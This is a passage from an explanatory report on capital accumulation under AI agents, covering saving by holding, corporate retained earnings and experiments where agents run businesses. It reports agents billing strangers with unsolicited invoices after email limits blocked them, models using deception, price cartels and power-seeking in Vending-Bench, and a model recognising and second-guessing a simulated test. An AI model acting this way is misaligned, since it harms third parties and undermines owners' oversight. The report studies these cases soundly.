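Capital can also grow without reinvestment or any other action by its owner, who only has to keep shares or houses as they rise in value. Andreas Fagereng, Martin Holm, Benjamin Moll and Gisle Natvik call this "saving by holding". In Norwegian tax records, they found that rich and poor households saved about the same share of their income, excluding capital gains. When they included the gains, the saving rate rose steeply with wealth, because richer households owned more of the assets that rose in value and did not sell them to spend the money.

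American data show a similar pattern. Van Langenhove (2026), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, finds that capital gains make up over 80% of total saving in the richest tenth of households. Earlier studies often compared the wealth of a group, such as the richest tenth, in two years and ignored the households that moved in or out of it in between. Van Langenhove uses survey data that follow the same households over time and still finds that rich households save more mostly because of gains they leave untouched.

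Those gains go mainly to people who were already rich. Campbell, Robbins and Wylde (2025) estimate in *The distribution of capital gains in the United States* that the richest 10% receive 75.7% of the gains and the richest 1% 45.3%. Owners sell so little that the effective tax rate on capital gains is only 5%.

Price gains can make a reinvestment rate misleading. Suppose a portfolio pays a 2% dividend and its price rises 6% a year. An owner who spends every dividend has a reinvestment rate of zero, yet the capital grows to 5.7 times its original value in 30 years. If the price rise counted as income, the rate would be 75%.

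A higher price does not always make an owner better off. Suppose shares worth $6,000 pay dividends of $300 a year, and the price doubles while the dividends stay the same. An owner who never sells still receives $300 a year. One who sells gains, while an agent that reinvests the dividends can buy only half as many new shares as before. Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues (2022) show in *Asset-Price Redistribution* that the effect on a person's welfare depends on how much they sell over time, net of what they buy, rather than on how much they hold.

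If share prices double, an owner's capital per hour of attention doubles too, even though the owner still holds the same shares in the same companies and has nothing new to supervise.

People also treat cash payouts differently from a rise in their balance. In *Stock Market Returns and Consumption* (2020), Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Kaveh Majlesi found that Swedish shareholders at every level of wealth spent more out of dividends than out of unrealised gains. The poorer half of households spent about 23 cents of each extra dollar of unrealised gains, and the richest 30% spent about 3 cents.

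When an agent keeps dividends in the account, the owner gets a higher balance instead of cash and will probably spend less without having decided to save more. The owner also loses a reminder to check the investments, since *The Ostrich in Us* finds that people log in when income arrives.

### Accounts that owners lose

Some owners lose track of an account. The Australian Taxation Office counted A$17.8 billion of lost and unclaimed retirement savings in mid-2024, only about 0.5% of the country's total. Most people who rarely look at their pension still know that they have one.

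The law usually protects owners who disappear. Under a 2008 law, British banks can pass the money in dormant accounts to a central fund that supports good causes, but the owner can reclaim it at any time. An account becomes dormant after 15 years without a transaction that the holder made or ordered.

AI agents could make this test for dormancy much less useful. An agent that trades every week on an old instruction arguably produces transactions that the holder ordered, so the account would never count as dormant, even if the holder had forgotten it or died. A better test for such accounts would be how recently a person logged in, changed an instruction or took money out.

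### Watching software at work

Handing work to software does not always reduce owners' attention. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi found that customers of an Indian brokerage logged in more often after they adopted a tool that recommended a portfolio. The customers still had to approve the trades, so the tool gave them more decisions to make.

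Agents that act without approval are a closer comparison. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent take every step without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users.

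These users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching for trouble, which fits the first half of Hendrycks' account of fading oversight but not the second. But they were present while the work was done, and a program that fails usually does so within minutes, whereas a bad investment can look fine for years. An owner who logs in every few weeks also has far fewer chances to interrupt.

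### Who reads the monitor's reports

An account that holds a few funds takes no longer to check as it grows, but only because other people monitor the underlying investments. With an index fund, which holds a little of every company in a market, auditors check the companies' accounts, regulators check the fund, and thousands of traders assess what each share is worth. The investor benefits from this work for a small fee. When an agent runs a chain of private shops, few outsiders monitor it, so the owner has to do more of the monitoring or pay someone else to do it.

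Owners could automate payment checks too. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a year, one of which is improper. A monitoring program that catches 99% of improper payments and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones would send the owner about 101 alerts a year. Reading them at five minutes each would take a little over eight hours, compared with more than 800 hours to check every payment.

If the business grows a hundredfold and the monitor stays the same, the alerts alone take about 840 hours. If the monitor also improves enough to wrongly flag only 0.01% of proper payments, the alerts take about 17 hours. The attention an owner needs to give therefore depends as much on the rate of false alarms as on the size of the capital. Monitors may or may not improve as fast as the capital grows.

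Automated monitoring protects an owner only if a person reads the alerts or a program acts on them on its own. A second program can sort the alerts, but it doesn't remove this requirement.

Owners could guard against this by giving the agent authority for a year at a time, with an instruction to stop investing and pay its cash into the owner's bank account if nobody renews that authority. The inertia that Madrian and Shea found would then limit accumulation. However, a good business might close because its owner was ill or on holiday. Owners might also renew without reading anything, although even that would show that someone was still responding.

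### Inattention that an owner can end

The 2.7% of Vanguard customers who never logged in still had their money, and they could presumably have started paying attention to it in an afternoon. For someone with a sensible fund and decades until retirement, not logging in may have been a good choice.

Inattention becomes more serious when it leaves the owner unable to act, which can happen without any conflict between the owner and the agent. The owner may die without telling the heirs about the account, or lose the only key to a wallet. Even an owner with full legal rights and a working password may find, after ten years, that the agent has built a business nobody else understands. If a quick sale would bring in only half of the business's value, the owner can still withdraw the money but has a strong reason not to.

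Login data doesn't show whether an owner can still withdraw the money or replace the agent. An owner who looks every week may be unable to replace the agent, and one who hasn't looked for ten years may be able to withdraw everything tomorrow. Trying to do these things is more informative. If the owner of a shop run by an agent withdraws $100 once a year, the withdrawal confirms that the account exists and that the owner can still reach it. To find out whether anyone else could run the shop, the owner would have to switch the agent off for a week.

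## What retained earnings mean in ordinary companies

Directors, rather than shareholders, usually decide what happens to a company's profits, and many companies keep most of the money. A business run by an AI agent may therefore be doing nothing unusual when it keeps its profits. Retained earnings can serve as a warning sign only if observers can tell ordinary corporate saving from money that owners can no longer reach.

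### Where the profit goes

Suppose a company makes a net profit of $100 in a year and divides it like this:

| Use of the profit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Dividends, paid to all shareholders | $20 |
| Buybacks, paid to shareholders who sell their shares back to the company | $30 |
| Retained earnings | $50 |

Dividends and buybacks are both payouts, so the reinvestment rate is 50%. If the company spends $45 of the retained $50 on machines and puts $5 in the bank every year for ten years, its accounts will show retained earnings of $500 and cash of $50. The retained-earnings balance is a running total of past profits, most of which the company has already spent.

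Accounting rules also make the retained earnings balance harder to interpret. Some companies record buybacks in a separate account, so their balance would grow by $80 a year instead of $50.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had retained earnings of $493 billion at the end of June 2026, according to its quarterly report to the US market regulator (*Form 10-Q*, 2026). It held $56 billion in cash, or $242 billion counting securities it could easily sell. Its retained earnings had grown by half in six months, mainly because shares and other securities it owned had risen in value. Those gains came to $136 billion before tax, compared with an operating profit of $80 billion. Cash rose by only $25 billion, and it would have fallen if Alphabet had not raised about $106 billion from lenders and buyers of new shares.

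### Four reasons to keep profits

Economists have four main explanations for high retention, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Who keeps profits | Return on the money kept | Payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good investments | Companies with more good projects than cash | Higher than shareholders could earn elsewhere | Low, while the company also raises money from outside |
| Life cycle | Young companies | High, then falling with age | Near zero at first, regular later |
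| Empire building | Mature companies with cash and few good projects | Lower than shareholders could earn elsewhere | Low until somebody forces them up |
| Tax | Companies whose owners would pay more tax on payouts | Could be anything | Postponed until the tax falls |

Shareholders care most about the return the company earns on the money it retains. If they can earn 8% a year elsewhere, a retained dollar that earns 12% a year forever is worth $1.50 to them, while one that earns 4% is worth 50 cents, even though the reinvestment rate is the same in both cases.

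DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz (2006), in *Dividend policy and the earned/contributed capital mix*, tested the life-cycle explanation on publicly traded American industrial companies. They divided each company's equity into the part it had earned and retained and the part investors had paid in. Most companies paid dividends when their equity was largely earned, but almost none did when investors had contributed most of it. In an earlier version, *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity* (2004), they found that this mix affected the decision to pay dividends more than profitability or growth did. This counts against the first explanation, which predicts that growth matters most.

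The retained-earnings balance is hard to use as a warning sign because, in these data, a large balance usually belongs to an old, profitable company that pays its shareholders regularly.

The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Why Do Firms Pay Dividends?* describes a calculation for the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers in 2002. If they had never paid dividends, they would have held $1.8 trillion in cash, or 51% of their assets, instead of $160 billion, or 6%. That was far more than they could plausibly have invested well. The calculation gives a rough idea of what a large, mature company would become under an agent told never to pay anything out.

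Managers may keep money for reasons of their own. In *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen used "free cash flow" to mean the cash left after a company has funded every project worth funding. Managers who like running a large company tend to spend this money on bad projects instead of returning it to shareholders. Jensen predicted that such companies would be more likely to lose money by diversifying into new industries than by expanding in their own. He also argued that debt can substitute for dividends, because a company can skip a dividend but has to pay its lenders.

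DeAngelo and colleagues' results also fit this account, since a company that pays dividends leaves its managers less money to waste. An AI agent doesn't want perks such as corporate jets, but telling it to "grow the business" gives it the same preference for growth that Jensen feared in managers.

The simplest explanation is tax. In the United States, companies pay 21% federal tax on profits, while the top rate on personal income is 37%. An owner who earns $100 through a company has $79 left to reinvest, compared with $63 if the money is taxed as personal income at the top rate. The owner owes a second tax when the company pays a dividend, but can put that off for decades.

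### Corporate saving since 1980

Companies were keeping more of their profits long before AI agents could manage money. *The Global Rise of Corporate Saving* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2017) reports that household saving funded most of the world's investment in the early 1980s, but by the mid-2010s corporate saving funded nearly two-thirds of it. NBER's summary of the research, which has the same title (2017), adds that companies as a whole went from borrowing from the rest of the economy to lending to it, in most industries and countries.

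The working paper behind both, by Chen, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2017), attributes the rise in corporate saving to lower interest rates, cheaper machinery and lower corporate taxes. In their model, these changes shift saving by about as much as it actually shifted. Profits also rose because workers received a smaller share of income, a trend that some people expect AI to strengthen.

Part of the rise depends on what counts as saving. The usual measure subtracts dividends from profits but ignores buybacks, which became more common over the same period. If a company that earns $100 switches from paying $50 in dividends to spending $50 on buybacks, its measured saving rises from $50 to $100, even though its shareholders still receive $50.

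Households own most companies, directly or through pension funds, so corporate saving is partly saving on households' behalf. When a company keeps a profit that its shareholders would have saved anyway, household saving falls and corporate saving rises by the same amount. National accounts cannot show whether the shareholders wanted the company to keep the profit.

The largest AI and cloud companies still keep most of their profits, but several now need outside money as well.

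### How much the AI companies reinvest

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of it went on data centres and the chips inside them.

| Company | Net profit, July–September 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter unless stated | Capital spending planned for the year |
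|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $26.5 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Amazon | $20.7 billion | −$42.4 billion over 12 months | $220 billion |
| Meta | $9.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $36.6 billion | Positive | $170 billion |

The planned spending figures come from Fitzgerald, and Microsoft's cash flow comes from the Chinese news service 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). The other figures come from Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026), Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results.

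Companies and journalists use "free cash flow" for cash from operations minus capital spending, whether or not the spending is wise. Alphabet took in $42.3 billion, spent $51.4 billion and so reported −$9.1 billion. If $20 billion of that spending had gone to projects not worth funding, Jensen would have counted $10.9 billion of free cash flow. A company can therefore report no free cash flow while wasting a lot of money.

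Alphabet's reinvestment rate, the share of profit it keeps, rose from 47% in the first half of 2025 to 97% in the first half of 2026. Excluding gains on securities and the tax on them, the rate rose from 38% to 92%. It rose mainly because Alphabet stopped buying back its own shares, on which it had spent $28 billion in the first half of 2025. Dividends stayed about the same.

People made that decision. Alphabet states in its 2025 annual report that its board decides on dividends "in its sole discretion". Investors also supported the spending with new money. In June, Alphabet announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Nobody had to buy those shares, so the sale is better evidence of consent than the inaction of existing shareholders.

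Good investment opportunities seem the most likely explanation so far. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, and D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's cloud business grew 39.3%, its fastest growth in nearly five years. But fast revenue growth does not establish that the spending will pay for itself. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capital spending now goes on equipment, such as chips, that it will have to replace within a few years. If demand for computing falls before then, the spending will look much more like empire building.

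A company can invest heavily and still return money to shareholders. Microsoft reported spending $45.2 billion on capital projects in the quarter and returning $10.2 billion to shareholders, 28% of its profit.

### How shareholders get the money back

Shareholders can vote to replace directors who refuse to pay out, but voting power is not always proportional to ownership. At Alphabet, Class B shares carry ten votes each, Class A shares carry one and Class C shares carry none. In July 2026, Class B made up about 7% of the shares and had about 59% of the votes. Around 57 registered holders owned all the Class B shares at the end of 2025. If these holders vote together, the other shareholders cannot force a dividend. Meta plans to issue a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027 to pay for investments and acquisitions without reducing the voting power of the people who control it now.

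Investors with a small stake can also campaign in public. In 2013 Carl Icahn bought Apple shares and pressed the company, which had very large cash reserves, to spend $150 billion on buybacks. Apple expanded its buybacks the following year, although by less than he wanted. Campaigns like this work by persuading other shareholders, so they have little effect where insiders hold most of the votes.

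A takeover replaces the managers. Suppose a company keeps $100 million a year and invests it at 4% while its shareholders could earn 8%. Each year's investment is worth only $50 million to them. A bidder who stops the investment can offer the shareholders more than the market price and still make a profit. Jensen used this reasoning in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers* to explain the merger boom of the 1980s. Deals totaled about $180 billion a year in 1985 and 1986, and 63 of them were worth more than $1 billion. Before 1980 there had been only seven that large. Takeovers are a check on managers, but a bidder still needs the votes, and few could afford a company of Alphabet's size. Dutta and Radner left this check out of their model of firms with excess reserves.

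A shareholder can sell shares without anyone else's approval. If a company earns 8% and keeps all of it, a holding of $10,000 should grow to about $10,800 in a year. The shareholder can sell $400 of it and be in the same position, before tax, as if the company had paid out half its profit. The company still reinvests 100% of its profit. But the $400 came from the buyer, so shareholders as a group have taken nothing out.

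Selling shares also works only at a fair price. If buyers expect the managers to waste what they keep, shares in a company with $100 of assets may sell for $70, and the seller bears the loss. A lower share price puts some pressure on a company that needs new capital. Alphabet's shares dropped more than 11% in after-hours trading when it published its third-quarter results, partly because of the cash it was using and the slowdown in its search business. If its share price falls 11%, a company has to issue about 12% more shares to raise the same sum.

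### Taxing what companies keep

In 1936 the United States introduced a surtax on undistributed profits. The rate rose in steps from 7% to 27% as a company kept a larger share of its income, so a company that kept all its income owed roughly a fifth of it. Businesses hated the tax, and Congress cut it sharply in 1938 and then let it lapse.

Some companies paid the surtax at high rates rather than distribute their profits. *Tax Policy, Internal Finance, and Investment* (Calomiris and Hubbard, 1995) used this to identify companies that found outside money expensive. A company willing to give up 27 cents to keep a dollar presumably could not borrow one cheaply. At companies that faced high surtax rates, but not at the rest, investment rose and fell with cash flow even when their opportunities stayed the same. This suggests that many of the companies that retained the most needed the cash, although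 a manager who wanted a bigger company for its own sake would also pay a lot to avoid asking outsiders for money.

Hubbard and Reiss (1989), in *Corporate Payouts and the Tax Price of Corporate Retentions*, found that companies also reduced their tax bills by shifting expenses and delaying revenue recognition. They conclude that any rule that makes managers pay out spare cash must also get them to reveal which cash is spare. An owner who tells an agent to "send me whatever the business doesn't need" has the same problem, because an agent whose goal is growth can find a use for every dollar.

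The accumulated earnings tax, which is still in force, is meant to settle this question case by case. *A resurgence of the accumulated earnings tax?* (The Tax Adviser, 2022) describes it as a 20% penalty on profits that a company keeps beyond the "reasonable needs" of its business so that its shareholders avoid tax. Unlike the minimum payout rule for foundations, it doesn't require a company to distribute a fixed percentage. It applies to ordinary US corporations however many shareholders they have, according to *What is the accumulated earnings tax* (ThinkAdvisor, 2024).

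A company's reasonable needs include future needs that it can reasonably expect. *Corporate Accumulation Penalty Taxes* explains that the company must have specific, definite and feasible plans for the money, and that the tax authority compares the company's needs with its liquid assets. Buying another business or lending to a supplier the company depends on can qualify. Investments unrelated to the business do not qualify, as the U.S. Tax Court noted in *Novelart Mfg. Co. v. Commissioner* (1969).

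Past savings also count toward a company's needs under the federal regulation *26 CFR 1.535-3*, so a company that needs $300,000 and has already accumulated $300,000 cannot justify keeping any of this year's profit. Most companies may accumulate $250,000 before they have to justify anything. The online shop that started with $10,000 and earns 8% a year would take about 42 years to reach that limit.

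This tax would hardly slow an agent that reinvests everything in its own business. The company in the first example has kept $500 over ten years, but it has spent $450 of that on machines. Only the $50 in its bank account is liquid, and that is the part the tax authority might question. An agent can also write a specific, definite and feasible plan for using the money in minutes, though a plan carries more weight if the board has approved it. A small limited liability company set up by a person is usually not subject to the tax, because its profits count as the owner's income whether or not the owner withdraws them.

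### Retention that owners can stop

Even when nearly all the income stays in the pot, what owners can do about it differs a great deal.

| Whose money it is | Can they change the payout? | Can they sell their claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A Class A or C shareholder in Alphabet | Only if the Class B holders agree | Yes, on any trading day |
| The sole owner of a shop run by an agent | Yes, by changing an instruction | Only if somebody wants to buy the shop |
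| A small shareholder in a private company | Rarely | Often only at a large discount |
| The church that received income from Holdeen's trusts | Only by going to court | No |
| Somebody who has lost the only key to a wallet | No | No |

Small shareholders in private companies deserve more attention than those in Alphabet. If an agent runs a company for ten investors and the majority never look at it, a small investor who does can neither outvote them nor sell at a good price. The company may be growing well, and this problem would not appear in its accounts.

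Past payouts also give some evidence of whether anyone is deciding how much profit to keep. Alphabet's payouts fell from about half its profit to almost nothing within a year, so the board clearly sets them and could raise them again. A payout that has stayed at zero for 20 years while the company's prospects and its owners' needs changed is more suspicious, because it suggests that nobody is deciding. A share price far below the value of the company's assets is also suspicious, because it may mean that investors do not expect to receive the money.

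The power to change a payout also covers only money the company has not already committed. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet has commitments of $1.08 trillion, some running past 2031. Its total assets at the end of September were $1.0 trillion. A new board could restart buybacks immediately, but it would still have to honour the contracts the old board signed.

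## Experiments in which AI agents run a business or a budget

AI agents running real businesses have mostly lost money so far, so they have had little profit to reinvest. Researchers have tested agents' ability to earn a return much more thoroughly than their tendency to reinvest by default, because nearly every prompt has told the agent to make money.

### Bottleneck Labs' two trials

In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent received a live iPhone app and $350. In 24 hours it gained five users and no revenue. It spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. It couldn't post on sites such as Reddit, and login errors hindered its attempts to buy adverts from Apple and Meta. It changed the app's price six times in the last 12 hours and ended by giving the app away.

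The trial's headline gives the loss as $447, but the agent's balance fell by $99.50. The other $347.50 is probably the cost of running the model, because Bottleneck Labs added that cost to the loss in its next trial. If so, running the model for one day cost about as much as the agent's starting capital.

The second trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours, with the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The models sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. Their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. Their combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, and running the models cost about another $2,800.

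One of the seven, Qwen 3.8, offered paid reviews of software projects. When email providers limited its messages, it switched to sending invoices through Stripe, a payments company that emails them to recipients itself. It sent strangers 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each, totalling $12,350, for reviews they had not ordered. Grok 4.5 billed another $81 in the same way. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. If everyone had paid, the seven agents' accounts would have shown takings of almost six times their starting capital in three days.

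Almost every agent also chose to do nothing for most of the 72 hours. Muse, for example, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Together the agents left 83% of their money unspent, neither investing it nor paying it out. That may have been the best choice for an agent with no profitable ideas.

### Selling to real customers

Every business in *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money, and doing very little was the best choice. The table shows the results for the three models, which ran five businesses each. The figures come from Faisal and exclude the cost of running the models.

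| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. It also turned away willing customers because it interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly.

Fable's result is more informative about whether agents will soon make a profit. All its sales came from Google adverts, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on one bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by humans. At 4%, the same adverts would have brought in about $1,640. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil, Fable's five businesses would have lost about $70 in total instead of $1,013.

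Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office for an AI agent to run. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it at first and lost money. Anthropic then switched to newer models, gave the agent better tools, and made it check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare. But the setting was sheltered, since the customers were Anthropic's staff, people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and the agent had to check with a person before buying anything.

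The shop also expanded, to a second machine in San Francisco and then to New York and London. Anthropic opened the new sites because employees elsewhere felt left out, so the expansion was not reinvestment. Anthropic created a second agent to act as chief executive and put the shopkeeper under more pressure to perform. This agent pushed for growth, telling the shopkeeper to "Build the empire" and setting a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 when the shop had taken in $2,649.

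The same chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the models' training to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, their training worked against accumulating capital, even though they were instructed to make a profit.

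Customers can exploit that generosity. At the Wall Street Journal, an agent running a version of the shop with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that Andon Labs' own shop in San Francisco was still short of customers and losing money fast in September 2026.

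### A simulated year with a vending machine

Agents earn far more in simulation. In *Vending-Bench 2*, each agent starts with $500 and one vending machine, and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. Suppliers may cheat it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The results in the table come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The last column subtracts the $500 and the cost of running the model.

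| Model | Balance after a year | Cost of running the model | Gain after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

Astra's balance grew to 31 times its starting amount, but the money probably did not compound for long. Halfway through the year, the balance would have been about $2,800 if it had grown by the same percentage every day, or about $8,000 if it had grown by the same dollar amount. Steady dollar growth is more plausible, because an agent with a single machine has no use for more stock once the machine and its storeroom are full. Astra's average profit of $41 a day is a 4% daily return on $1,000 but only 0.3% on $15,000.

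Even a strong strategy would hit this limit. Andon Labs estimates that such a strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, assuming a constant profit of $206 a day once the agent has learned what sells. The gain would therefore come from running one machine much better rather than from reinvesting more.

The surplus therefore piles up as cash, which the scoring also encourages. Andon Labs gives agents no credit for unsold stock, so a well-run business should stop restocking near the end of the year.

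Competition lowered returns when GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 ran machines at the same location. Compared with playing alone, average balances were 27% lower for GPT-6 Sol, 25% lower for Grok and 12% lower for Opus. Rivals in this version can start price wars, and they all run for the full year, so the winner has no time to take over the market.

Another weakness of the simulation is that models increasingly recognise it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th. It remembered details from the paper that introduced the test, and it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it never qualified for wholesale prices. Yet a few weeks later, Fable 5.2 was the only model that sold steadily to real customers. A low balance in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that a model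 can't run a business, and a high balance may partly reflect familiarity with the rules.

### Trading contests

A trader can compound profits more easily than a shopkeeper, because the profits can go straight into larger positions without new customers. Nof1, an American AI research lab, has run two seasons of a trading contest called Alpha Arena. According to 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), several leading models each receive real money and trade it without human intervention, and anyone can follow their profits and losses.

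Contests like this can show whether a model follows its own risk limits or panics after a loss, but they are too short to show which model would accumulate most. A rough rule for telling skill from luck is

years needed = (2 × yearly volatility / yearly advantage)²

Suppose a model's skill adds 10 percentage points a year to its return. If its portfolio typically swings in value by 60% a year, as it easily might with cryptocurrencies, an observer would need 144 years of results to be reasonably confident of the skill. Sixteen years would be enough if the swings were 20%. The winner of a single season could well be the model that took the largest risks.

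The contest requires models to keep their profits in the account, so a model's reinvesting everything it makes for a season is no evidence of what it would do if it could send the money to somebody.

### Energy, loans and elections

One recent experiment comes closer to that question because it gave agents no economic strategy to follow. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, built 24 small simulated worlds, each with six identical agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models and lasting up to 25 days. Every agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 units a day, plus 0.08 for each call to its model. An agent that reached zero dropped out permanently. Agents that pay for their own computing in open markets face a similar constraint with real money.

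New energy came only from solving cybersecurity puzzles. Three puzzles appeared each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, so at least three of the six agents got none. The agents could send messages, hold elections and give each other energy. In some worlds the elected leader decided who got the puzzles, while in others the leader had no power and the system assigned them at random.

The agents soon began to help each other and to bargain. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, they made 86 transfers of energy, 32 of which let an agent meet a daily charge it would otherwise have missed. Candidates promised puzzles in return for votes, and one who broke such a promise later admitted it. Across all 24 worlds, Zhang and Shang found 20 loans, counting a transfer as a loan only if the agents mentioned a debt and the borrower sent energy back within a day. In a separate world without any puzzles,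 the agents talked and voted but never transferred energy.

Zhang and Shang did not measure saving but, judging by their totals, the agents had little to save. The 72 agents in the main comparison started with 2,736 units and earned another 944. Their charges came to about 3,840 units, slightly more than they had in total, because an agent's last charge could exceed its remaining balance. The average agent lasted 11 days. A surplus was possible, since the puzzles were worth 70 units a day and six agents cost only about 29, but the agents were not good enough at solving the puzzles.

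Even a rich agent could not have compounded its energy, because energy kept an agent running but did not produce more. An agent with 100 units had no better access to puzzles than one with 10, unless it used its wealth to win votes. Power over the puzzles mattered more than wealth, since leaders who could assign them gave themselves a larger share, and energy became more unequal than in the worlds with powerless leaders.

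In four other worlds, the agents could still see and transfer their energy, but running out had no effect. They made only 1 transfer, compared with 41 in matched worlds where energy mattered. They still competed for the puzzles, with 36 promises of access and 89 contested elections. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing agents wanting more of something they did not need. But developers train models to solve problems, so the agents may have wanted the puzzles themselves, or treated the energy display as a score.

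When Zhang and Shang removed the instruction to survive but kept the charges, agents rescued each other about as often as before, and all of them still ran out of energy.

### Obedience or a tendency to accumulate

Agents could compound capital because somebody told them to or because they tend to accumulate it anyway. The difference matters to an owner who wants them to stop. Changing one sentence in the prompt will stop an agent that is only following instructions, but one that tends to accumulate might keep finding reasons to hold on to the money.

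Most of the experiments cannot tell these apart, as their prompts and rules show.

| Experiment | What the agent was to do | Where a surplus could go |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, first trial | Grow the business as much as possible | Into the app or advertising |
| Bottleneck Labs, second trial | Make as much money as it could | Into any business it liked |
| *Vending-Bench 2* | Maximise its final bank balance | Into stock, then cash |
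| Project Vend | Generate profits | Into stock or, if people agreed, new sites |
| *AI Agent Economics* | Survive, in most worlds | To other agents, or nowhere |

None of these experiments gave the agent an owner who would welcome a payout. In the first four, an agent that kept all the money was doing its assigned task.

Models differ in how they go about that job. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model had largely given up the deception and power-seeking of its predecessors, although it still joined price cartels. These habits returned with the next model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes its plan to supply a competitor while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." Both models had the same instruction to maximise the balance, so the instruction can't explain the difference. This is evidence that models have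 dispositions of their own that affect how they pursue a large balance, but it doesn't show whether they would want one without being asked.

A better test would vary the goal, the payout rule and the time horizon separately. It could adapt the simulated vending business to let the agent invest any surplus in more machines, which would each cost $1,000 and earn $5 a day. The agent could also send money to its owner at any time.

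The agent's prompt would set one of three goals: grow its balance, pay the owner whatever the business did not need, or keep the business running. The third prompt would not mention the surplus. Under one payout rule, money would stay in the business unless the agent sent it to the owner. Under the other, spare cash would go to the owner every month unless the agent asked to keep it. Comparing the two rules would separate a tendency to accumulate from the inertia that Madrian and Shea found in people.

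| Goal and payout rule | An obedient agent | An agent that leaves defaults alone | An agent that tends to accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow the balance; money stays | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Keeps the money |
| Pay the owner what the business doesn't need; money stays | Pays it out | Leaves it as cash | Finds new "needs" and buys machines |
| No mention of the surplus; money goes to the owner | Lets it go | Lets it go | Asks to keep it |

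The first row is roughly what researchers have tested so far, and all three agents behave identically in it.

To vary the time horizon, researchers would tell half of the agents that the business will close after 90 days and the other half that it will continue indefinitely. A machine takes 200 days to pay for itself. One bought with 90 days left and no resale value would lose $550, so even an agent instructed to grow its balance should stop buying. An agent that kept buying would be expanding for no financial reason, although it might instead have miscalculated the return. Asking it beforehand to calculate the return on a machine would help to rule that out.

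Some saving would be sensible under any of the goals. Dutta and Radner's firms need reserves to get through bad years, and a careful agent would keep some too, so the researchers would have to check whether the reserve levels off. An agent that builds up three months of expenses and then starts paying its owner is being prudent, but prudence is a poor explanation if the agent keeps raising its own target as the balance grows.

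Three goals, two payout rules and two horizons make 12 combinations. If the share of surplus that agents keep varies by about 30 percentage points between runs, 36 runs of each combination would usually be enough to detect a difference of 20 points between any two combinations. GPT-6 Sol costs $104 per simulated year, so the 432 runs would cost about $45,000 if they all lasted a year, and less if some ended after 90 days. The researchers should repeat the test with several models, since a behavior found in one may not appear in another.

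Researchers should also repeat the experiment with something other than a business. A model has read about many companies that grew, and may take growth for granted when told it runs one, even if the prompt never mentions growth. An agent managing a school library's budget has no such example to follow. If it also put spare money into a growing fund instead of buying books or returning the money to the school, obedience would be a much less plausible explanation.

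## AI agents that already hold and reinvest money

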